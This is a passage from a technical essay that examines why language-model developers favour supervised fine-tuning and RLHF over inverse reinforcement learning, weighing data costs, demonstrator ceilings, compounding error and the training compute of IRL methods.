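| Reddit summaries (2020) | About 123,000, written by the posters | 64,832 |
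| InstructGPT (2022) | About 13,000 prompts | About 33,000 prompts, with 4 to 9 responses ranked for each |
| Llama 2 (2023) | About 27,500 | About 1.4 million |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | About 2.3 million, mostly written by models | 200,000 pairs |

The Llama 2 row gives the figures usually quoted for the chat models in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which work out to about fifty comparisons for every demonstration. A developer who buys in those proportions presumably finds another comparison better value than another demonstration, but that preference reflects how useful comparisons are as well as what they cost.

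Comparisons also become outdated as the policy changes. In one of the 2017 experiments, a program that knew the game's true score replaced the human judge and compared only clips from the start of training. The Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies. Stiennon and colleagues found that a policy pushed hard enough against a fixed reward model eventually produced summaries that people liked less as the predicted score went up. The remedy is to keep paying for new comparisons of the current policy's output, and Meta retrained Llama 2's reward model about once a week. IRL also needs fresh samples from the policy, but it compares them with demonstrations it already has, which avoids the cost of having people judge them.

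Language models have since replaced many of the human judges, as in Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, which makes comparisons much cheaper, but using them to write demonstrations makes those much cheaper too. Commercial providers usually charge several times more for a token that a model writes than for one that it reads. If the ratio is five and a response is 300 tokens long, a demonstration costs as much as reading 1,500 tokens. A judge that reads two responses and gives a one-word verdict costs about 600, not counting the cost of generating the responses. If the judge writes 200 tokens of reasoning before the verdict, that rises to about 1,600, slightly more than the demonstration.

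The proportions changed once models could write the demonstrations. In the Olmo 3 row, demonstrations outnumber pairs by more than ten to one, and the team labelled the pairs without a judge, much as Ibarz and colleagues had labelled their expert's clips in 2018. The price of human demonstrations may explain what OpenAI did in 2022, but it can't explain why the Olmo 3 team, which had 2.3 million demonstrations, didn't infer a reward from them.

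Several papers from 2024 to 2026 reverse the price argument, objecting that comparisons are noisy and costly while demonstrations are abundant. The labels were noisy, with labelers agreeing with each other only 72% to 73% of the time in both the Reddit and the InstructGPT projects. In the Reddit project, taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% but tripled the price, and both teams mostly paid for one label per comparison. Even low-confidence labels were useful, since Stiennon and colleagues found that discarding them generally made the reward model less accurate.

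Having many demonstrations is only a limited advantage. The Reddit dataset began with about 3 million posts, but even after heavy filtering, people preferred the policy's summaries to the ones that remained. The abundance of demonstrations is a sound objection to the claim that comparisons are cheap, but it doesn't answer the argument about people's ability to demonstrate the task well.

### Does the demonstrator set a ceiling?

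Ibarz and colleagues say that imitation can't significantly exceed human performance. For exact copying this is simple arithmetic. In the earlier example with three responses worth 0, 1 and 2, the demonstrator's average reward was 1.35, and a perfect copy gets the same. (A developer can do a little better by always taking the copy's most probable response, which here is the best one. Stiennon and colleagues found that sampling of this kind worked best for their models.)

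The ceiling doesn't apply to IRL in the same way, because once IRL has recovered the rewards, the developer can optimize them harder than the demonstrator did. In the same example, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 raises the average reward to 1.76. This works because the demonstrator's mistakes were random, so the demonstrator's probability of giving the best response was still the highest relative to the reference policy's.

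Suppose instead that the demonstrator has a bad habit and writes the worst response 53% of the time, the middle one 29% and the best one 18%, for an average reward of 0.65. IRL then assigns the highest reward to the worst response. If the developer lowers $\beta$ to 0.1 to outperform the demonstrator, the policy writes the worst response 76% of the time and the average reward falls to 0.30. So although IRL can correct a demonstrator's random errors, it amplifies consistent ones.

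Comparisons can correct both kinds, provided the judge doesn't share the habit. This is the strongest form of the argument about ability, and it depends on the difference between how well people judge and how well they write. The copying model of 2019 shows what happens when the judges have a bad habit. Comparisons also have a limitation that demonstrations lack. They provide information only about responses that somebody has already produced, so if the policy never writes a certain kind of good answer, no judge can prefer it. This happened with Montezuma's Revenge.

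*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) shows that a learner can beat its demonstrator without any judge if it knows which features of behaviour are good and which are bad, even without knowing how much each one matters. If a taxi driver's route takes 30 minutes and includes four hard left turns, a route that takes 25 minutes and includes three is better however one weighs time against turns, as long as both are undesirable. The learner looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed margin over the expert, which is never below zero because the learner could always copy the expert. For text, it is difficult to list such features, because length, confidence and detail are good in some answers and bad in others.

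*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, a method that starts with poor demonstrations ranked from worse to better. T-REX fits a reward that explains the ranking and then optimizes that reward, and the resulting policies outperformed their demonstrators. It counts as IRL because the reward comes from demonstrations, but the information about which direction to improve in comes from the ranking, which is a set of comparisons. This supports the view that comparisons are what takes a policy past its demonstrator, though the things compared can themselves be demonstrations.

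The Reddit summaries show how this problem would affect IRL on text. Stiennon and colleagues included the posters' summaries among those that labelers compared, so people decided whether a demonstration was better than the model's attempt. IRL always treats the demonstration as better, because it raises the reward of demonstrations relative to whatever the policy currently writes. That is mostly right early in training. But by the end of training, people preferred the large policy's summaries to the posters' about two times in three, so IRL on those demonstrations would have pulled the policy back towards summaries that people liked less.

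## Was supervised imitation good enough without a reward?

SFT teaches a model to continue text that the demonstrator wrote. When the model generates, it continues its own text, which may contain mistakes, and its training data has no examples of how to carry on after one. Researchers who study text generation call this mismatch exposure bias. Roboticists call the result compounding error, because one mistake puts the model in an unfamiliar situation where it is more likely to make another. IRL offers a remedy, since it trains the model on its own responses. If language models suffer badly from compounding error, SFT was a poor substitute for IRL, and the popularity of SFT needs another explanation.

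### How errors grow with length

Suppose a driving policy that copies an expert earns one point for every step it stays on the road, and makes a mistake once in every thousand steps. If a mistake takes it off the road for good, it loses an average of 4.9 points on a 100-step trip and 368 points on a 1,000-step trip, which is 75 times the loss for a trip ten times as long. If the policy can get back on the road within five steps, it loses only about 0.5 points on the short trip and 5 on the long one.

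The classical bounds generalize this example. If a behaviour-cloned policy errs at a rate of $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations that the expert visited, its shortfall against the expert over $T$ steps can grow as fast as $\varepsilon T^2$. The growth can be quadratic because the policy can make a mistake at any step, and each mistake can spoil all the steps that follow.

DAgger, an algorithm from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), lowers the bound to about $\mu\varepsilon T$, where $\mu$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. In tests on a 3D racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

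DAgger needs an expert who can respond to the model's own output. For text, a writer would have to supply the right next token after each of the model's half-finished sentences. Nobody would do this by hand, although on-policy distillation does something similar with a teacher model as the expert. IRL needs only the original demonstrations and the ability to try things out, which is easy with text. Theory gives some support for IRL. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, cite a result that, for policies that learn each step separately in a small environment, knowing the transitions reduces the number of demonstrations needed from the order of $T^2$ to the order of $T^{1.5}$.

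### When copying is enough

The main result of Foster and colleagues weakens this motive for IRL. They analyse behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that SFT already uses. Suppose the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's shortfall is then at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the largest total reward a response can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The length $T$ does not appear, so if the logarithm equals 1,000 and there are 100,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 8% of the maximum reward, whether responses have 50 tokens or 5,000.

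The proof works because it counts errors by whole responses instead of single steps. A learner that departs from the expert's path loses at most $R$, whether it departs once or a hundred times, so we only need to bound the chance that it departs at all. That chance is the same whether we follow the learner or the expert, since their paths are identical until the first departure. We can therefore use the demonstrations to estimate how often the learner will go wrong on its own. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policies, no algorithm can improve on this result in general, even if it can consult the expert during training.

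Whether this applies to language depends on the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes a limit on the total reward, which text usually has because developers tend to score a complete response once. It also works best when the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. Human writers vary their answers, which violates the assumption of a consistent demonstrator, but Foster and colleagues have a second theorem for that case. With a fixed maximum reward, its guarantee still doesn't depend on length, but the shortfall shrinks more slowly, and halving it can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

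Realizability, the assumption that the learner's network could represent the demonstrator exactly, is harder to check. It is plausible when one language model copies another of similar size, but nobody knows whether it holds for a human writer. If it fails, a misfit that is small at each step brings back the factor of $T$, but one that is small under a stricter measure over whole responses does not.

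*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds little hope, at least in the worst case, of an efficient algorithm that does substantially better than next-token prediction. It leaves open whether some interactive methods could get past the barrier, and it expresses doubt that its notion of misfit is meaningful for pre-training language models. It is therefore weak evidence either way about IRL.

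The bound also assumes that longer tasks are no harder to learn. Foster and colleagues tested this by training policies to imitate other neural networks. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari shooting game, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps did not noticeably increase the shortfall, measured on a common reward scale. But when they trained a small transformer to copy another one that completed sequences of brackets, which must close in the right order, the shortfall did grow with length. They attribute this to the task getting harder, since a rough measure of the expert network's complexity grew too. Writing is probably more like the brackets, because a long report takes planning that a two-line answer doesn't. A harder task needs more or better training data whatever the method, though, so this kind of growth is not in itself a reason to prefer IRL.

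### Do language models' errors compound?

Measuring exposure bias requires separating the mistakes a model would make anyway from those caused by its own earlier mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) does this with an oracle, a model that stands in for the true source of the text. The paper compares the tested model's total error on text it generated itself with its average error per token on the oracle's text, multiplied by the number of tokens generated. If the average error is 0.02, we would expect a total of 1.0 after 50 tokens, so a measured total of 1.3 would mean 30% excess error.

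Researchers found that accumulated error grows with the length of the generated text, and that perplexity, the standard measure of a language model's quality, largely misses this error because it reflects only the average error per step. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) adapts their measure of accumulated error and calculates it at a length of 15 tokens, where the error begins to amplify.

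However, not all growth in error with length comes from exposure bias. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) compares two versions of GPT-2 on test sentences of different lengths. On long sentences, both had larger errors than the average token error times the length. Since these were test sentences, the models weren't reacting to their own mistakes. Something else made long sentences harder, perhaps that any particular long sentence is rarer.

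According to a popular argument, the problem is much more severe. If each token has an independent chance $e$ of being wrong, the chance that a response of $n$ tokens contains no error is $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 0.1%, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 1% for 5,000. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, using other researchers' measurements. They argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as context accumulates. If only 5% of 1,000 tokens could go wrong, the chance of a correct response would be 95% instead of 37%. They also point out that errors tend to differ between samples, so a majority vote over several answers recovers much of the lost accuracy. A developer can use voting with a model trained by SFT alone.

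*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a departure from the simple formula in the opposite direction. On repetitive tasks with a single right answer at each step, models were nearly perfect on short sequences, but beyond a certain length their accuracy fell faster than exponentially. Almost every token matters in such tasks, which may explain why the result differs so much from Arbuzov and colleagues' account.

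This is also weaker evidence for exposure bias than it appears. If a sequence counts as correct only when every step is right, errors after the first can't lower the score further. A faster-than-exponential fall therefore means that the chance of a first error at each step rises as the sequence gets longer. The model has no earlier mistake to react to at that point, so practice at recovering from mistakes would not obviously help.

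### A token that cannot be taken back

Compounding error justifies training a policy on its own behaviour only if the policy can learn to recover. A car that drifts towards the verge can steer back, but a language model that writes a false sentence in its answer can't delete it. In the classical bound, a single bad token can lose the whole reward, in which case DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) write in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the usual case for interaction doesn't seem to hold for language models unless they can backtrack.

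(Some mistakes are milder. After an odd word, a model can still learn to continue sensibly instead of falling into repetition, so training on its own text may help even without deletion.)

*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) added a backspace action that deletes the previous token, which lets the model backtrack. Human text contains no backspaces, so the paper inserted wrong tokens into the demonstrations, each followed by a backspace.

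Cundy and Ermon start from adversarial imitation, in which a critic learns to tell the demonstrations from the model's own text. Because training two networks against each other is difficult, they use a change of variables that expresses the critic through the scores the model already computes for each possible next token, similar to what DPO does with its reward model. This leaves a single loss on a single network, though training still needs samples from the model.

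Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned Llama-2-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model, with SequenceMatch and with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SequenceMatch model was more accurate at addition and subtraction in different number bases after each method had used 5,000 training questions. They also started the SequenceMatch model off with wrong digits in four test problems. It deleted them every time and reached the right answer in three.

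On general web text, SequenceMatch scored 0.91 and SFT scored 0.85 on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text as a whole resembles human text, with 1 as the best score. A model trained on the backspace examples with the ordinary loss scored 0.84, so the backspace token did not help by itself.

This is evidence that recovery can be taught when it is possible, but the gains were modest. A variant of SFT that penalizes repetition scored 0.89, within the margin of error of the SequenceMatch result. The improvement on multiplication, from 49% to 56%, was also small compared with the noise. On texts of 1,024 tokens, each training step took about five times as long as with SFT.

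Reasoning models have another way to recover. They can write that a step was wrong and redo it, and if the reward depends only on the final answer, the abandoned step makes the response longer but doesn't lower the reward. Practice on a model's own mistakes should therefore help most in long reasoning. Developers do train models on their own responses there, but they usually get the reward from a checker.

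### What a reward stage adds

SFT also has practical advantages. It minimizes one loss over a fixed dataset, needs no samples from the model during training, and is easy to monitor. When Foster and colleagues trained their walking robot, the loss on held-out demonstrations was a good predictor of the trained policy's reward. The alternatives can be sensitive to design choices. When Cundy and Ermon replaced the measure of mismatch in SequenceMatch with another standard one, accuracy on the arithmetic task fell from 85–90% to 60%, and the gradients spiked frequently.

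Even so, most developers add reinforcement learning after SFT, and Swamy and colleagues ask why it helps. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it trains on, and sampling from the policy creates no new information. They prove that fitting a reward model and then training a policy on it gives the same result as fitting the policy directly, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards and the optimization is perfect.

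They have a similar result for demonstrations. SPIN, a self-play method, trains a model to prefer each demonstration to a response that the model has just written. In a simplified version of SPIN, the model's own responses contribute this term to the average update:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y|x)] = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y|x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so the term vanishes and the average update equals that of SFT. Comparing demonstrations with the model's own text is therefore not enough to improve on copying. Any gain must come from something else, such as how a separate reward network generalizes.

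The reward stage helped in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts from human comparisons, using DPO throughout so that the two approaches differed only in their data. One set of models trained directly on the comparisons, while the other trained on the policy's own summaries, 25 for each prompt, with a reward model picking the best and worst. The second approach won by 10 to 12 percentage points when GPT-4o judged the summaries, although both used the same human data.

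Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that do well under that rule. In support, a reward model much smaller than the policy worked almost as well as one of the same size. They also tested cases where judging should be no easier than writing. The advantage shrank to about one percentage point for two-word summaries. It disappeared when the reward measured word overlap with a particular reference summary, since a judge would then have to know the reference and could simply write it out.

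This argument is close to the original case for IRL, since Ng and Russell also assumed that a reward is simpler than the behaviour it produces. It is a better argument for IRL on text than compounding error, because it doesn't require the model to recover from its mistakes. But the experiments used comparisons. Swamy and colleagues cite similar gains with demonstrations, but those need separate examination. They also expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited data. It showed no sign of vanishing on the Reddit comparisons, but developers who can generate millions of demonstrations may be closer to the point where it does, at least for ordinary requests. A simple reward also doesn't have to come from demonstrations. Olmo 3, for example, uses a fixed judge and checking programs.

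## Is inverse reinforcement learning too expensive for language models?

IRL has long had a reputation for being slow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a survey of the field, says many IRL algorithms are slow because they solve a reinforcement learning problem in their inner loop, and *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) gives the same explanation. These complaints came from work on simulated robots and games, where the networks are many thousands of times smaller than a language model. If IRL was too slow there, it should be impractical for language models.

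The argument that IRL requires too much computation holds for the earlier algorithms that gave IRL this reputation. It is much less convincing for later algorithms, which removed most of the inner loop. Developers who run RLHF or RLVR already do most of the computation that remains.

### Where the nested loop comes from

To test a candidate reward against demonstrations, we have to find the policy that optimizes it, which is itself a reinforcement learning problem. If the policy behaves differently from the demonstrator, we adjust the reward and solve the problem again. If this takes a hundred reward updates and each reinforcement learning run takes a day, training lasts more than three months.

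Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, write this out for language models as an optimization problem with two levels. Let $r_\theta(x,y)$ be a reward model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\pi^*_\theta$ be the policy that does best on that reward after the drift penalty. The outer problem is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{demonstrations}}\,[\log \pi^*_\theta(y|x)]$$

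In words, we want the reward whose best policy gives the demonstrations the highest probability. To see how the reward should change, take the logarithm of the exact solution to the RLHF objective:

$$\log \pi^*_\theta(y|x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \frac{r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z_\theta(x)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\theta$, and the second contributes $\nabla r_\theta(x,y)/\beta$ to the gradient. The third is the logarithm of a sum over every possible response $y'$, and differentiating it gives

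$$\nabla \log Z_\theta(x) = \sum_{y'} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y')/\beta}}{Z_\theta(x)}\cdot\frac{\nabla r_\theta(x,y')}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*_\theta}[\nabla r_\theta(x,y')]$$

The last step works because the fraction inside the sum is exactly $\pi^*_\theta(y'|x)$. Putting the pieces together gives the maximum-entropy gradient:

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[\nabla r_\theta(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*_\theta}[\nabla r_\theta(x,y')]\Big)$$

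Each update raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the text the best policy currently produces. When the policy's text matches the demonstrator's, the two changes cancel and the reward stops changing.

In the earlier example, the three responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the demonstrator writes them with probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. We set $\beta$ to 1 and give each response its own adjustable reward, starting at zero. The best policy for a zero reward is the reference policy, so the gradient for each response is the demonstrator's probability minus the reference probability, or about −0.32 for A, −0.01 for B and +0.33 for C. Adding these numbers to the rewards moves the best policy to 0.39, 0.32 and 0.30. We then repeat the update, each time using the new policy's probabilities in place of the reference probabilities.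 After eleven updates, every probability is within one percentage point of the demonstrator's. The rewards are −0.96, −0.02 and 0.99, so the gaps between neighbouring responses are close to their true value of 1.

Each of those updates required finding the best policy for the current reward, which takes one line of arithmetic when there are three responses.

### Why nobody can sum over every text

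With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $Z$ has about $10^{94}$ terms for 20-token responses alone.

A large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make inverse reinforcement learning impractical. Pittsburgh also has an astronomical number of taxi routes, but Ziebart and colleagues didn't have to list them, because different routes pass through the same junctions. A driver at a given junction has the same options for finishing the trip however she got there, so the algorithm needs only one number for each road segment, which sums up all the ways of reaching the destination from that point. It computes these numbers backwards from the destination, then runs forwards to find how often the best policy uses each segment.

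In text generation, the state is everything written so far, so two responses that diverge never reach the same state again. A response that begins "The sky is" and one that begins "The sky looks" stay in different states even if every later word is the same. A table with one number per state would therefore be at least as long as the list of possible responses. The remaining option is to sample responses, as in RLHF.

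### How researchers shrank the inner loop

Early inverse reinforcement learning algorithms fully solved for the best policy each time the reward changed. *RAIL* (2017), a paper on imitation learning, describes Abbeel and Ng's 2004 apprenticeship learning as estimating the expert's reward and then using reinforcement learning to find the optimal policy for it. Ng and Russell's algorithm for learning from sampled behaviour also finds a new optimal policy for each new reward. Ziebart and colleagues ran a complete pass over the road network for each update.

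*Guided Cost Learning* (2016), by Finn, Levine and Abbeel, replaced the exact sum with an estimate from samples. Suppose that some policy $q$ writes the samples. Each sample then gets a weight of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/q(y|x)$, which corrects for responses that $q$ writes too often or too rarely. If $q$ is the reference policy in the example with three responses, the weights for A, B and C are 1.00, 2.72 and 7.39, and their average over many samples approaches the true $Z$ of 2.79. (Finn and colleagues worked on robots and had no reference policy, but the principle is the same.)

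The estimate is reliable only while $q$ resembles the best policy. As a rule of thumb, we need around $e^D$ samples, where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the best policy from $q$. In the example, $D$ is 0.32 and a handful of samples is enough. If $D$ is 10, we need about 22,000 samples for every prompt, and if it is 30, about $10^{13}$. Guided cost learning continually trains $q$ on the current reward to keep it close to the best policy as the reward changes. This way, the reward can be updated without first finishing a round of reinforcement learning.

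*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), by Ho and Ermon, cut the inner loop to a single step. The method, known as GAIL, is the standard form of adversarial imitation. It trains a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the policy and not from the demonstrator. Written for whole responses, the objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log D(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[\log(1-D(x,y))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

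where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. *Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey, sets out the loop. The policy produces some samples, the discriminator takes one gradient step towards telling them from the demonstrations, and the policy takes one reinforcement learning step towards fooling the discriminator. Then the loop repeats.

For a fixed policy, the ideal discriminator gives each response the policy's probability divided by the sum of the policy's and the demonstrator's. For the reference policy in our example, that is 0.74 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.27 for C. If the policy's reward is $-\log D$, the rewards are 0.31, 0.68 and 1.29, so the discriminator ranks the responses correctly before the policy has trained. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, the ideal discriminator gives every response 0.5, which makes every reward 0.69. GAIL therefore ends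 with a good policy, but its final discriminator is useless as a reward for training another policy.

*IQ-Learn* (2021) removes the alternation by learning a single function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the reward for choosing action $a$ in state $s$ plus all the reward that can be earned afterwards. For text, $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next token. $Q$ determines the policy, which gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. $Q$ also determines the reward for a token, which is $Q(s,a)-V(s')$, where $s'$ is the text with that token appended and $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ is the value of the text $s$. (These formulas omit a discount factor and a scaling constant.) For a fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one $Q$, and each $Q$ to exactly one reward function, so an algorithm can search over $Q$ without solving for the best policy separately.

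For example, suppose that after "The color of the sky" the only options are "is", with a $Q$ of 2, and "was", with a $Q$ of 1. The value of the text so far is $\log(e^2+e^1)\approx 2.31$, and the policy picks "is" 73% of the time. If the text has a value of 1.5 after adding "is", the implied reward for that word is $2-1.5=0.5$. A language model's next-token scores can serve as $Q$, and SequenceMatch uses this change of variables.

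Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rearranged the IQ-Learn objective into a form that makes its cost easy to see. For each token of a demonstration, the loss is

$$-\log\pi(a|s) + \lambda\,\big(V(s)+\log\pi(a|s)-V(s')\big)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss, and it is the whole loss if $\lambda$ is zero. The expression in brackets is the implied reward, because $V(s)+\log\pi(a|s)$ equals $Q(s,a)$. The second term therefore penalizes implied rewards far from zero. SFT does not constrain $V$, because adding 5 to every score at one position changes $V$ but leaves the probabilities unchanged. IQ-Learn uses $V$ to connect each token to the ones after it.

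This version needs only the demonstrations, not samples from the policy. The policy therefore gets no practice on its own responses, which was IRL's remedy for compounding error. Wulfmeier and colleagues also built an online version that adds the model's own samples. Adding them barely changed accuracy but made the responses more varied.

Other researchers kept the reward and the policy separate and made the inner reinforcement learning problem easier. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove that the number of interactions traditional IRL needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With two possible actions and 50 steps, that is on the order of $10^{15}$ interactions. They find this perverse, because imitating an expert should be easier than solving a reinforcement learning problem once, let alone repeatedly.

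The exponential number of interactions comes from exploration. A learner in a large maze may wander for a long time before it finds the exit, but the demonstrations contain points along the right path. Swamy and colleagues start the learner from these points. One of their algorithms works backwards from the last step, so the learner chooses only one action at each step, with the later choices already made. The number of interactions then grows only polynomially with length. In the worst case, though, the learner's errors still grow with the square of the length, so their practical algorithm mixes these starts with ordinary ones.

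Starting from the middle of a demonstration is easy with text, since a program can cut the response at any token and let the model continue. But the exponential bound probably never mattered much for language models, because it applies to a learner that has to find good behaviour from scratch. After pre-training and SFT, a language model already writes responses that resemble the demonstrations.

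### What one training step costs

Wulfmeier and colleagues at Google DeepMind timed the main options on T5, an older family of Google language models, in sizes from about 250 million parameters (base) to 3 billion (XL). The table lists the time in milliseconds for one update and, separately, for generating one batch of responses.

| | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
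| IQ-Learn update | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| GAIL update | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Sampling | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

On T5-XL, an IQ-Learn update without sampling takes 31% longer than an SFT update. GAIL has to sample, which brings its total to about 3,230 milliseconds, or 3.1 times as long as SFT (5.7 times on T5-large). In all three columns, generating the responses takes at least about as long as the GAIL update, because a model writes a response one token at a time but can process all the tokens of an existing response in parallel.

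Some of the gap comes from the amount of text processed, because the IRL batches included online samples and were larger than the SFT ones. Timings also depend heavily on hardware and code, and using separate machines for sampling can shorten a run but requires more equipment. These timings are per step, so total training time also depends on how many steps each method needs. Even so, a slowdown of three to six times is far smaller than that of the classical nested loop, which implies hundreds of complete reinforcement learning runs.

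Offline IQ-Learn takes only slightly more compute than SFT and needs no new infrastructure, yet none of the open recipes uses it. This suggests that compute requirements are not the only reason developers avoid inverse reinforcement learning.

### An inner problem that was cheap

The largest published application of IRL is in Google Maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), by Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, learns travellers' route preferences from trips that users made with navigation switched on. The road network has about 200 million states, compared with Ziebart's 300,000. The previous approach, which used predicted travel time plus hand-designed penalties, matched the driver's whole route on 42.8% of trips worldwide. The learned reward matched 49.6%, a relative improvement of about 16%. The team reports a 24% improvement for two-wheelers.

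As with text, the result of every move on the road network is known in advance and demonstrations are plentiful, but the inner problem is easier. A junction usually has fewer than ten exits, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. Because routes meet, Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm can quickly find the best route to a destination without any training. A trip in one region also gives little information about roads in another, so the team split the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each one in parallel. They also merged any road segment that has a single exit with the segment it leads to, since the driver has no choice to make there.

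Barnes and colleagues then further reduced the computation needed for the inner problem. Their algorithm applies the maximum-entropy model only for a fixed number of steps after the driver leaves the demonstrated route, then assumes the driver takes the best route, which it finds with Dijkstra's algorithm. On a smaller set of cities, with the same kind of reward network, a method that always assumed the best route matched 46.8% of driving trips. Using the maximum-entropy model for one step raised this to 49.9%, using it for every step gave 50.1%, and the team's algorithm gave 50.3%. Almost all of the benefit came from the first step, which suggests that IRL can work well without solving the maximum-entropy problem in full. Training the worldwide model still took so much computation that the team made most of their comparisons on these cities.

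Chatbot developers also lack one of Google's reasons for wanting a reward. Google can compute the reward for every road segment once, store the results, and find the best route between any two places with a fast graph search. A learned policy would have to run a network at every step of every requested route, which Barnes and colleagues call computationally untenable in many online services. A chatbot has to run its policy at every step anyway, because that is how it generates a response. Its developer needs the reward only during training, or to filter responses afterwards, and a policy trained by copying can be deployed without one.

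### What RLHF already pays for

RLHF and RLVR also train on sampled responses, and developers run both at scale. Sun and van der Schaar correctly list the demand for computing among the main obstacles to applying reinforcement learning to more language tasks, but it applies equally to every method that trains on sampled responses. The computing needed for sampling can explain why some teams stop at SFT, but not why a team that runs reinforcement learning against a fixed judge doesn't run it against a reward learned from demonstrations.

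RLHF amounts to one pass through IRL's outer loop, which IRL repeats. In the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, each cycle labels every demonstration as better than the policy's own response to the same prompt, refits the reward model with the Bradley-Terry rule, and trains the policy on it. They note that finding the best policy for every reward would be a computational burden, so they limit the number of policy training steps. They argue theoretically that training can still converge as long as each cycle improves the policy. On a dataset of conversations they ran two cycles, which would cost about as much as two rounds of RLHF, minus the price of the comparisons. Meta retrained Llama 2's reward model weekly, which shows that a large developer will accept a repeated outer loop, even when people have to supply new labels each time.

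Inverse reinforcement learning still has some overhead that a fixed reward avoids, most obviously a second model to train. A checking program takes almost no compute, and a frozen reward model only has to score responses, but a discriminator also has to learn. With the usual optimizer, training stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight, so a discriminator takes about four times as much memory as a frozen reward model of the same size and numerical precision. The GAIL set-up of Wulfmeier and colleagues used a policy, a discriminator and a value network that predicts future reward, each starting as a copy of the language model. RLHF with PPO also has a value network, so what GAIL adds is the discriminator's training. On T5-XL, this training accounts for at most 1,410 of the 3,230 milliseconds per step, and probably much less, because the 1,410 milliseconds presumably include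 the updates to the policy and the value network.

The addition is larger when the discriminator has to reason. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train a critic that compares the policy's answer with an expert's and writes out its reasoning before deciding which one is the expert's. They avoid the memory cost of a second network by having the same network play both roles, but the critic still has to write. It writes once to score each of the policy's answers, and again to produce verdicts for its own training. If it trains on as many pairs as the policy has answers, the system generates three texts for every one that RLVR would need. (A fixed language-model judge that reasons before scoring brings the total to two.)

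A reward that keeps changing also slows learning and makes progress harder to monitor. With a frozen reward, a rising score means that the policy is getting better at what the reward measures, and engineers can see when progress stops. In adversarial imitation, the score depends on both the policy and the current discriminator. In the GAIL example, a policy that matches the demonstrator perfectly earns 0.69 per response, but so does a policy that has made no progress if its discriminator has learned nothing yet. The team needs a separate evaluation to tell these cases apart. Cai and colleagues compared their method with RLVR on Countdown, a number puzzle with a simple checker, using identical settings. Their method needed more training iterations to reach a similar level, because the critic has to learn to tell the answers apart before the policy can learn from it.

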